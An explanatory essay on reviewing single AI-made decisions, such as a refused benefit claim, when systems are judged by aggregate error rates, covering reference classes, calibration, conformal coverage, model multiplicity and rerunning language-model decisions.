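# Judging an individual AI decision when the system was built to be right on average

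## How a system can meet its target and still fail a person

Governments, hospitals, banks and carmakers use AI systems to make decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, whether a scan needs a second look or whether a car should brake. In some cases the system prepares the decision and a member of staff signs it off. The organisation running the system usually judges it against an aggregate target, a performance level set over many decisions, such as "at most 1% wrong". This target allows some errors, and each error has a decision subject, the person whom the decision was about or whom it harmed. When that person complains, the organisation can often point to a good overall record. Even if the record is accurate, it doesn't settle whether this decision was right, whether something in the system needs repair or whether the person should get redress.

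### Why averages leave errors behind

Most of these systems learn their rules from past cases. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the standard method. The system uses what it has on file about a case to give an answer, ŷ, which may differ from the truth, y. The developer chooses a loss, ℓ(ŷ, y), that measures how bad each combination of answer and truth is, and then looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss, E[ℓ(ŷ, y)], over the whole population. Because expected loss is an average, one person's case makes up only a tiny share of it.

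Suppose a benefits office counts a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. The rule that minimizes expected errors, given the files, is to grant a claim whenever entitlement is more likely than not. This rule refuses everyone whose file gives a 30% probability of entitlement, although three in ten of them are entitled. If the office instead counts a wrong refusal as four times as bad as a wrong payment, then at probability p the expected harm is 4p from refusing and 1 − p from granting, so it should grant whenever p is above 0.2. Fewer entitled people are then refused and more money goes to people who are not entitled, but an entitled person whose file gives a 15% probability is still refused.

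Real models fall short of this ideal. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) lists several reasons a model may be wrong about particular people: people like them are rare in the training data, the model is too simple to capture the pattern, conditions have changed since the developers collected the data, or the inputs leave out the fact that sets these people apart.

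Developers report results as averages. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative. Cen and Raghavan point out that a rule can score well on such measures without guaranteeing anything for a specific individual. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), developers usually treat 100% accuracy as a sign that the model fits its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases. An agency that approves a model with a known error rate has therefore accepted some errors before the first claim arrives. An expected error is one whose kind and frequency the accepted rate allows for.

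### Ana and the 800 errors

Imagine a benefits agency whose model decides 100,000 claims a year. The agency's target is an error rate of at most 1%, and it meets that target with a measured rate of 0.8%, or 800 errors. The model refuses 10,000 claims, including one from Ana, who was entitled to the money.

Suppose that all 800 errors are refusals like hers. The same year then yields several error rates, all of them correct:

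| What the agency counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all claims | 800 / 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Wrong refusals among all refusals | 800 / 10,000 | 8% |
| Wrong refusals among all entitled claimants | 800 / 90,800 | about 0.9% |
| Wrong grants among all grants | 0 / 90,000 | 0% |

The agency will probably publish the 0.8%. Someone holding a refusal letter has more use for the 8%, which is ten times as high because the 90,000 successful claims have dropped out of the denominator. The headline figure does not settle how the errors fall, either. If half of the 800 were wrong payments, only 4% of refusals would be wrong. And the target itself is looser than it sounds: an agency that refused only 1,000 claims a year could get every single refusal wrong and still report 1%. (Even the 8% need not be Ana's own probability of a wrong refusal. That depends on her reference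 class, the group of similar cases from which one takes the figure.)

At a congressional hearing in April 2026, officials of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) put the accuracy of disability and other benefit claims at over 94% (GovExec, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). Representative Tim Kennedy replied that this was the accuracy per issue, and that the accuracy per claim was 83.31%. One claim can raise several issues, and a single wrong issue makes the claim wrong. Three issues per claim with independent errors would produce about this gap, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is roughly 0.83. Sandra Flint, a VA official, defended counting by issue because it shows where in a claim things go wrong, whereas a score per claim "sort of masks what the real challenges are". That is a fair reason for a manager who wants to fix the process, but a veteran waiting for a correct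 decision on the whole claim will care more about the accuracy per claim.

The VA's figures measure staff and software together, because its AI tool gathers evidence and officials say employees make the final decisions. The accuracy rate was also still below target, according to The War Horse, a news outlet. More recently, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* that employees complained of an automated tool making mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

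### Appeals, audits and incident investigations

Ana can get her refusal looked at again in three main ways, and only one of them is in her own hands.

In an appeal, the decision subject starts a review that can change one decision. The reviewer looks at Ana's claim and may grant it, but the other 799 people stay refused unless they appeal too. This is one reason to be careful with the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn.

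An audit reviews a sample of decisions to judge the whole system. The agency, an inspector or a regulator starts it, and it can lead to new rules, better checks or a different target. For its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General drew two samples of 80 automated decisions from about 8,100. One sample included only deaths involving high blood pressure, because early testing had suggested that those decisions were less accurate. The office made recommendations about the automation process, the quality checklist and a modernisation plan submitted to Congress. A random sample of 160 decisions from Ana's agency would contain one or two errors on average and would have a 0.16% chance of including her claim.

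An incident investigation is an inquiry into one harmful event to find its causes and prevent a repeat. The operator, a regulator or an independent body usually opens one after serious harm. If Ana had lost her home after the refusal, investigators might trace the decision back through the model, the data and the staff who handled her file. They could recommend changing any of these, or switching the system off. Any compensation for Ana would normally be decided separately.

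Public bodies need more than one kind of safeguard. In 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, directed US federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for AI with significant effects on the public. The National Law Review's list of these safeguards includes testing the system before deployment and offering remedies or appeals to the people affected.

The United Kingdom's 2020 exam grades show what can happen when a system relies too much on appeals to correct individual results. After the pandemic closed schools, regulators in all four UK countries used statistical models to calculate grades from teachers' predictions, rankings of students and past results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* describes extensive checks on the output, largely at an aggregate level, which showed, for instance, that attainment gaps between groups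 had not widened. Few people looked at individual results before release, and the regulators expected the appeal process to deal with any problems. News coverage then focused on students whose grades were far from their teachers' predictions. The Office considered those concerns predictable and thought that quality assurance should have explored such cases. All four countries eventually reissued grades based on what schools had originally submitted.

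### Four questions about one decision

Any of these reviews can go wrong if the reviewer confuses four questions: whether the outcome was wrong, whether the decision was reasonable at the time, whether the case reveals a fault in the system, and what is owed to the person.

Suppose Ana's file contained a payroll record showing wages above the income limit, but she had lost that job three weeks earlier. Her former employer sent the notice late, after the model had refused her claim.

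The outcome was wrong because Ana met the conditions for the benefit and did not get it. This is a judgement in hindsight, made knowing the outcome and the later evidence.

The decision was still reasonable given what was known before the outcome. Payroll records are usually reliable and nothing else in the file contradicted this one, so a careful official with the same papers would also have refused.

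Her case gives no sign of a system fault, meaning a correctable cause in the design, data or operation that makes errors of one kind recur. One late notice from one employer does not meet that description, although a reviewer who found forty such notices would have to reconsider.

The agency still owes Ana her back payments. Her entitlement depended on her actual income, so the agency's good reasons for misjudging that income do not reduce what it owes her. It is more debatable whether the agency should also compensate her for losses such as bank charges in the meantime.

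The assessment would change if the employer had sent its notice on time and the agency's import software had dropped it, as it did every notice in a certain format. Ana's outcome and the sum in back payments would be the same, but there would be a system fault, and the agency would have reason to search for everyone else whose notice went missing. The refusal would also be harder to call reasonable, since the agency held the decisive document. The model's 0.8% error rate might be the same in both versions.

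Reviewers can sometimes assess whether a decision had sufficient grounds even when they can never find out whether it was correct. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a judge who denies bail because the defendant might not turn up for trial. Because the defendant stays in jail, he can never show that he would have come, but a reviewer can still ask whether the judge had sufficient grounds for the prediction.

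Treating these questions as one mostly benefits the operator. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* builds on work from 1996 by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed that people treated software "bugs" as natural hazards for which no one had to answer. Statistical error is even easier to treat this way, because some of it really is unavoidable. But that doesn't mean this particular error was unavoidable, and even if it was, someone may still owe Ana something. The paper also raises the question of who is owed an answer when a system errs more often for one group and a member of that group is harmed. It may be the harmed person, or everyone who ran the higher risk.

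A system can also reach the correct outcome through a faulty process. The VA's system for death claims, which follows predefined rules rather than rules learned from data, can grant monthly payments to a veteran's survivors with no human involvement. Claims that it cannot grant go to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the evidence supported payment for most of the 8,100 automated grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, whatever else the system had used. At least 7,000 notices left out the findings in the claimant's favour, which the law requires and which bind later decision-makers. A survivor could therefore receive the right sum but have no written record of findings that would protect them in a later dispute.

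These were system faults. A VA analyst reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, and the office in charge closed the report that month without acting on it. The problem persisted for years, partly because the quality checklist for automated claims covered whether the grant was correct but hardly covered how the system had reached and explained it. Some outcomes were also wrong, with at least 190 decisions leading to improper payments worth at least $2.7 million. An accuracy score would have reflected those errors but almost none of the other faults.

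### Human officials and models

These problems predate computers. Human officials also generalise from past cases and make mistakes at some steady rate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the fairness textbook, gives the example of an insurer who charges more for a bright red sports car because such cars have more accidents. A highly skilled driver pays the higher price too, whether a person or a computer calculates it. Two clerks may also treat identical claimants differently. Institutions developed fixed procedures partly to limit this, and they also began to give reasons for decisions and let people challenge them. The chapter argues that machine learning in such settings replaces the bureaucracy more than it replaces any one person's judgement, so people can fairly demand the same protections from it.

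A model differs from human decision-makers mainly in that it applies one rule to everyone. A clerk who misreads payroll records mishandles only their own files, but a model with the same weakness can repeat the error across all 100,000 claims. Cen and Raghavan describe a job applicant whom a popular hiring algorithm underrates. Human employers make different mistakes, so one of them might hire her. If they all use the algorithm, she may be rejected repeatedly.

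Fixed inputs make this worse. The textbook chapter describes an assessor filling in a form for an automated system that allocated home care. The assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A human decision-maker who was told about the amputation could have taken it into account at once, but the system had no input for it.

A model's consistency also helps reviewers. The agency can rerun the model on Ana's file with the payroll entry changed and see whether the refusal turns into a grant, provided it has kept both the model and the file. A clerk could not decide the claim afresh in this way. The rerun shows what the decision depended on, though not always why. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), testimony to Congress from the US government's audit office, warned that further automation of disability claims could make errors harder to detect because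 AI systems are so opaque.

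## What an average says about one person

The model Ana's agency uses was more than 99% accurate overall, but 8% of its refusals were wrong, so the refusal Ana received doesn't have a 99% chance of being right. Anyone estimating how likely the model was to be wrong about Ana first has to decide which other people to group her with.

### Three error rates for Ana

Suppose the agency goes back over every refusal from that year and establishes which ones were wrong. Ana had worked in a hotel, and the model refused her claim because of a payroll record, so she belongs to at least three groups:

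| Group that includes Ana | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a refusal | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| People refused because of a payroll record | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |
| Hotel workers with a refusal | 500 | 150 | 30% |

All three rates are correct. Payroll records are usually reliable, which is a reason to use the low figure, but hotel jobs often end at short notice, which is a reason to use the high one. The agency could combine the two facts by looking only at hotel workers who were refused because of a payroll record. If there were 40 of them and six of the refusals were wrong, the rate would be 15%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 29%. If the agency also matched on Ana's age, her district and the length of her last job, she would probably be the only person left in the group. The group's error rate would then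 be 100%, which nobody could have known before the review.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn was writing about it in 1866. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition from Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The problem arises when a person belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group contains the other. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rule favours the hotel workers over everyone with a refusal, but it doesn't settle the choice between the hotel workers and the payroll group, because they only partly overlap.

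Roth and Tolbert retell a philosophers' example about a rodeo that most of the crowd entered without paying. The probability that one spectator, Alfred, didn't pay is 99%, 33% or 10%, depending on whether one groups him with spectators, Canadians or former boy scouts. They also recall a woman at a Washington club who handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, mistaking him for an attendant. Most of the attendants were black, but they all wore uniforms, so clothing would have been a far better guide than race. Someone has to notice that clothing matters, though. Roth and Tolbert think a machine-learning model has the same problem, because training it amounts to finding such groupings automatically.

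### Whether Ana has a probability of her own

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid examines what a probability for a single case could mean. The statement that Ana's refusal had an 8% chance of being wrong could mean that 8% of a group's refusals were wrong. That may be true, but it describes the group. The statement could also mean that the model would err in 8% of endless repetitions under identical conditions, but nobody can repeat Ana's claim. Some philosophers hold that a single event has an objective chance, much as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill. Dawid objects that they offer little guidance on finding the value of that chance, except by going back to frequencies.

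He leans towards treating the 8% as a personal probability, meaning the odds at which someone would bet given what they know. Two people who know different things about Ana can then hold different probabilities without either being mistaken.

Dawid uses the example of estimating Sam's risk of dying within a year. He sees no clear reason why the figure should settle down as one adds more detail about Sam, and not much evidence that it does, because the group of people who match Sam shrinks until only Sam is left.

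Dawid instead takes someone's forecasts as given and tests them against outcomes over many cases. A single outcome is almost useless for this. If a forecaster gives Ana's refusal a 2% chance of being wrong, and it turns out to be wrong, that result is compatible with a forecast of 2%, 30% or 90%. It would refute only a forecast of exactly 0%. If the forecaster gives the same 2% chance to each of 4,000 payroll refusals, about 80 should be wrong, and a count of 300 would discredit the forecasts.

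Dawid showed that if two forecasters use the same information, and both pass every test of this kind that can be built from it, their probabilities must become almost identical in the long run. But a forecaster could change any finite number of those forecasts and still pass, so the result doesn't fix the probability for any single person. Dawid also thinks forecasts shouldn't be judged by how close they come to people's objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!"

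On this view, a probability always depends on the information behind it, so more information can change it. Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics that a risk assessment should use. This would sacrifice detail but produce forecasts that people can test. He adds that someone might then appeal because the assessment left out relevant information about their case, and that they would have to make a good case for the appeal. The late notice from Ana's employer is this sort of information.

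### Calibration for smaller and smaller groups

The simplest of Dawid's tests compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. Calibration is stricter because it checks each score separately. Write X for the contents of a file, f(X) for the model's score, and Y for the truth, with Y = 1 if the claimant is entitled and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if, for every score v that it gives,

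P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v.

If a model is calibrated, 10% of the claimants it gives a score of 10% are entitled. This is useful to an official who has to act on the scores, but a model can be calibrated without telling people apart. For example, where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe how this can hurt people. Suppose the members of a disadvantaged community are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. A lender can give every member the community's average score and remain calibrated, while members who would reliably repay lose their chance of a loan. Their remedy is multicalibration. The developer picks a collection C of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α, and requires roughly that

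|P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X ∈ S) − v| ≤ α

for every group S in C and every score v. To get there, an algorithm looks for a group and a score where the model is off, shifts those scores, and repeats. The finished model is no less accurate than the one it started from.

If C includes hotel workers, the overall error rate of 8% can no longer mask hotel workers' 30% error rate. But the groups have to be large, and the model has to be able to identify their members from the file. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't support.

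Suppose a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's but got much gloomier forecasts. That is true, but nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. Claimants whose employers are about to send a notice late are like those sunny days. As a group, they got scores that were far too low, but this doesn't show that the model was miscalibrated for any group it could have distinguished.

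Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the matter from the auditor's side. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files, some with the patients' real outcomes and some with outcomes drawn at random using the model's probabilities. The model passes if the board can't tell which is which. Formally, for a person i, a real outcome o*, a simulated outcome õ and a model p, every test A in a chosen family must satisfy

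|P[A(i, o*, p) = 1] − P[A(i, õ, p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

How demanding this requirement is depends on what the board is allowed to see. The board might see only files and outcomes. If it also sees the model's prediction for each file, the requirement is closely equivalent to multicalibration. It might also be allowed to query the model about patients of its own choosing, or to read the code. Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions, passing tests that use query or code access can require a much more complex model. They see this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a model as well as study its past predictions.

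A model that passes gives Ana some assurance, because no test in the family can find evidence against its scores. Its score for her may still be wrong. Suppose half of a group are certain to have one outcome and half are certain to have the other, and no feasible test can separate them. A score of 50% for everyone then passes, although it is wrong for every member.

### Ranges that hold on average

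Some systems give a range instead of a single score, and a method called conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to that range. Suppose the agency estimates claimants' current monthly incomes. In split conformal prediction, it fits a model on half of its past cases and measures the size of the model's errors on the other half. It then finds the distance that covers about 95% of those errors, say $200. A new claimant with an estimated income of $1,500 gets a range of $1,300 to $1,700.

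As long as new claimants come from the same population as the old ones, the range C(X) will contain the true income Y at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.95.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage, because it averages over everyone who might apply. Ana would prefer conditional coverage, which holds for people with exactly her features x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.95 for every x.

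Accuracy on average can be very different from accuracy for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for 0% of those under 25. Similarly, if people who have just lost a job make up 5% of claimants, the agency's ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of claimants overall, as long as they are right for everyone else.

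Nobody can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the population. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that a method that guaranteed it for every possible population would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every x. The proof concerns features that vary continuously, so that no exact combination has a positive probability of recurring. Without assumptions, we can't rule out an abrupt change at exactly Ana's values, so we can't rely on past cases near hers. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average and the median outcome of people with given features.

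Barber and colleagues considered a weaker promise, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way for the agency to keep this promise is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members (0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05). The ranges would then be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better for all such groups at once. The agency can get more useful ranges if it limits its promise to groups of similar people that it defines in advance. Alternatively, it can assume that outcomes change smoothly with the features, in which case coverage for each person improves as data accumulate.

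### Equally accurate models that disagree about Ana

The agency could have chosen a different model with the same error rate, and might then have paid Ana. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions.

When a decision has only two possible answers, two models disagree only on cases that exactly one of them gets wrong, so low error rates limit how often they disagree. If the chosen model has error rate R and a competitor's rate is at most ε higher, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. At Ana's agency R is 0.8%, so an equally accurate model could decide up to 1.6% of claims differently. All 1,600 of those claims could be ones the chosen model refused. A second model might grant the 800 claims that the chosen model wrongly refused, and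 also 800 that it rightly refused. The second model's error rate would still be 0.8%, but it would have granted the claims of 16% of the people who were refused.

Models with similar accuracy can disagree much more where prediction is harder. Marx and colleagues studied the data behind the debate over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of people a different prediction, and for 44% the prediction depended on which of the competing models was used. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) used a different margin, comparing 100 models whose losses differed by less than 0.05. It found conflicting predictions for 38% of people in the COMPAS data and 50% in an education dataset. Many of these people had scores close to the dividing line, where a small change can flip the prediction.

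Marx and colleagues were searching for models that disagree. Two models from separate training runs usually differ less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines diagnostic models, cites a result that two such models can be expected to disagree about as often as each is wrong. At Ana's agency, that would be about 800 claims.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied over 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which has used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built many similarly accurate models with different internal weights, and these agreed about individual prisoners much more than the theoretical worst case suggested. So the existence of competing models doesn't show that any particular decision was arbitrary, and a reviewer has to check the case itself. *Measuring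 consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) offers one measure for this, which counts how often competing models, given slightly altered versions of a person's file, conflict with the decision on the real one.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) observes that if one model denies a person a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, that person may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair. But agreement among models doesn't prove that a decision is correct. For example, every sensible model might have refused Ana with only the old payroll record on file.

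### Settling disagreements with data

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two models disagree substantially about many people, data can show that at least one of the models is wrong.

Suppose model A gives 1,000 claimants an average entitlement probability of 20%, and model B gives the same people 50%. Nobody can check one claimant's probability, but the agency can find out how many of the 1,000 were entitled. If 45% were, model A is clearly wrong about this group, and the agency adds 25 percentage points to A's scores for them. Across all 100,000 claims, this lowers A's average squared error by the group's share of the claims times the square of the shift, or 0.01 × 0.25² = 0.000625. The agency then looks for another large group on which the models differ. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop,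 and it stops only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

This is consistent with the disagreements Marx and colleagues measured, because they compared models of one fixed type, such as linear rules, and a corrected model can differ in type from the original.

The amount of data required is manageable for a large agency. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, about 34,000 records (ignoring constant factors) are enough for two fairly good models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five standard datasets, using pairs of models with similar accuracy whose scores differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. The procedure always finished within seven rounds and nearly always eliminated disagreements of that size. When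 they merged a larger set of models, however, the order of merging affected the final accuracy, so it must also have affected some people's scores.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure guarantees agreement between models but not truth. If half of all days are rainy, no one can tell from past weather whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the rainy days were fixed in advance. They also discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else is little comfort to him. Because there are few people like him, Roth and colleagues suggest that an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them.

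Singh and Castillo propose a similar policy for prisoners, assigning each one the lowest risk that any of the similarly accurate models gives. They find it effective against arbitrariness. But it may increase, and can never reduce, the number of future reoffenders whom RisCanvi rates as low risk, and external audits had already found that it misses many. For a benefit claim, the equivalent drawback would be some extra wrong payments, which seems easier to accept.

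Cen and Raghavan would apply this caution even when models don't visibly disagree. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that an accurate rule suits the person they are judging. The greater the possible harm, the more confident the decision-maker should be that this person isn't an exception.

### Facts about Ana and guesses about her

UK data protection law gives a separate reason to distinguish a system's record from the truth about one person. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses "statistical accuracy" to mean how often an AI system gets the right answer. It warns that the overall figure usually needs to be broken down by type of error.

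Accuracy in the legal sense means that an organisation must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal data it holds are not factually incorrect or misleading, to keep them up to date where necessary, and to correct or delete errors without undue delay. This covers an AI system's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't require the system to be right every time. Many outputs are guesses about a person, and the ICO wants records to label them as statistically informed guesses and to show where the data came from and which system made the inference.

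If Ana's agency were in the UK, the payroll entry would count as a statement of fact under ICO guidance, and the model's low score would count as an inference. Once the notice arrived, the agency would have to correct any record that still showed her as employed, and it should note on the file that the score came from outdated data. If the score could still affect her, Ana could ask the agency to add information that counters it. The ICO has had this guidance under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so the details may change.

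## Reconstructing a decision and running it again

Error rates for groups can't show how the agency came to refuse Ana. To find out, a reviewer has to recover what the system used when it decided her case, run the case again, and then change parts of the case to see what the refusal depended on.

Rerunning a decision is easy with a conventional scoring model, which normally gives the same file the same score. Suppose instead that Ana's agency uses a language model, which reads the whole file and writes a decision. Suppose also that Ana had stated on her claim form that her hotel job was over. The payroll record in her file conflicted with that statement because it showed wages above the limit, and the model refused her claim.

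### The decision record

| What to recover | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The file as it stood when the model decided | Whether the refusal was reasonable at the time (once the employer's late notice is in the file, it looks absurd) |
| The exact model version | Whether a rerun tests the model that refused Ana or its successor |
| The instructions and settings | Whether the model ignored a rule or never received it |
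| Any rules or documents the software retrieved | Whether the model misread the income rule or had an outdated copy |
| The full output, with any scores | How close the decision was |
| What staff saw and did | Whether an official checked the refusal or just clicked "confirm" |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar list for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It adds the agent's tools, its memory and the point at which a human takes over. The list is meant to help trace a changed outcome to the right cause. If Ana's agency replaced its model and rewrote its instructions in the same month, and kept neither old version, a reviewer who reruns the decision and gets a grant can't tell which change produced it.

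It is easy to lose track of which model version made a decision. For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. They sent their requests to "jev-latest", a name that doesn't specify a version, and didn't log which version answered in the main runs. They did log it in a separate test that day, in which the same version answered all 2,250 requests. An agency that discovers a year later that it didn't log the version will probably have no other record of it.

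A good record can be enough to settle a dispute without rerunning the decision. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 programming students with no staff in the room. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Of 23 appeals, 13 came from one recurring error, and every student it affected got a correction.

### Why the same file can get different answers

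A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely draw can change the rest of the text and lead to a different decision. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

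Answers can vary even then, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The calculation for Ana's file can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is calculated to be more probable.

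The company asked one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same, but that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test.

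Short decisions vary less than long texts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five decision models answered all 50 questions the same way in both runs, and the fifth did so for 96% of them. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports the same answer in all three runs for 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model. General language models can also be consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 12 models decided each clinical case ten times, and 11 of them made the same decision every time on at least half of the cases.

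Decisions that change when rerun tend to be close ones. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated a grading task five times, Jev changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 40% and 60%. But a close case can look stable. If a model gives refusal a 51% probability and the software always picks the more probable answer, Ana gets a refusal every time. This is a good reason to log the probabilities as well as the decision.

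### One refusal in 20 runs, or 19

Suppose the reviewer runs Ana's original file 20 times, with the same model and settings. If the model refuses her claim once, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying refusal rate is about 1% to 24%. If it refuses 19 times, the interval is about 76% to 99%. Twenty runs are therefore enough to tell these two cases apart, but not to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 15% one. Even 20 refusals out of 20 would be compatible with a model that grants the claim up to about 16% of the time. More runs would narrow the interval, and with 10 refusals in 200 runs, it would be about 3% to 9%.

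If the model refused Ana in one of 20 runs, her refusal was probably due to chance, and the agency will struggle to give a reason for it that doesn't apply equally to the 19 grants. If it refused her in 19 of the runs, chance is a poor explanation, and the reviewer should look for what in the file, the instructions or the model produces the refusal. Neither result shows whether Ana was entitled.

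The reviewer should choose the number of runs beforehand and report every result. Otherwise an agency could rerun the file until it got the answer it wanted.

Some systems build repetition into the decision itself. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that runs its model several times and takes the majority answer on each element of a case. If the runs are independent, a majority vote of five would cut a 5% chance of refusal to about 0.1% and raise a 95% chance to about 99.9%. Voting therefore reduces occasional errors, but it makes an error more likely when the model gets a case wrong more than half the time.

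### Scoring repeated success

The same overall error rate can involve very different amounts of luck. At the extremes, a model that wrongly refuses about 800 entitled claimants a year might refuse the same 800 on every run, or it might give each of the agency's 90,800 entitled claimants a 0.9% chance of refusal on any run. Rerunning the 800 refused claims would turn none of them into grants in the first case and nearly all of them in the second.

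Developers have measures for this. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which AI agents deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k tries at the same task. If the agent succeeds c times in n runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark then averages over tasks. If the right decision is to grant Ana's claim and the model does so in 19 of 20 runs, the estimate for ten tries is 50%, because a random ten of the 20 runs will include the refusal half the time. An older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k tries. That suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but Ana gets only one decision.

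A model that is right 98% of the time has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of being right ten times in a row if the tries are independent and every case is equally hard. If it always gets 98% of cases right and always gets the other 2% wrong, the chance is 98%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when tries share a hidden cause, such as the difficulty of the case, the true rate of repeated success is at least as high as the product of the single-try rates.

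In an early τ-bench result reported in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries at the retail tasks and on all eight tries 25% of the time. If every try at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others, so its 61% average was a poor guide to how it would handle any particular customer's request.

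*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, that were run five times on each task in two benchmarks. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, although accuracy had risen a lot. One of the paper's consistency measures averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that wrongly refuses Ana 19 times in 20 therefore scores 0.81, the same as one that rightly grants her claim 19 times in 20, so a reviewer needs the success rate as well.

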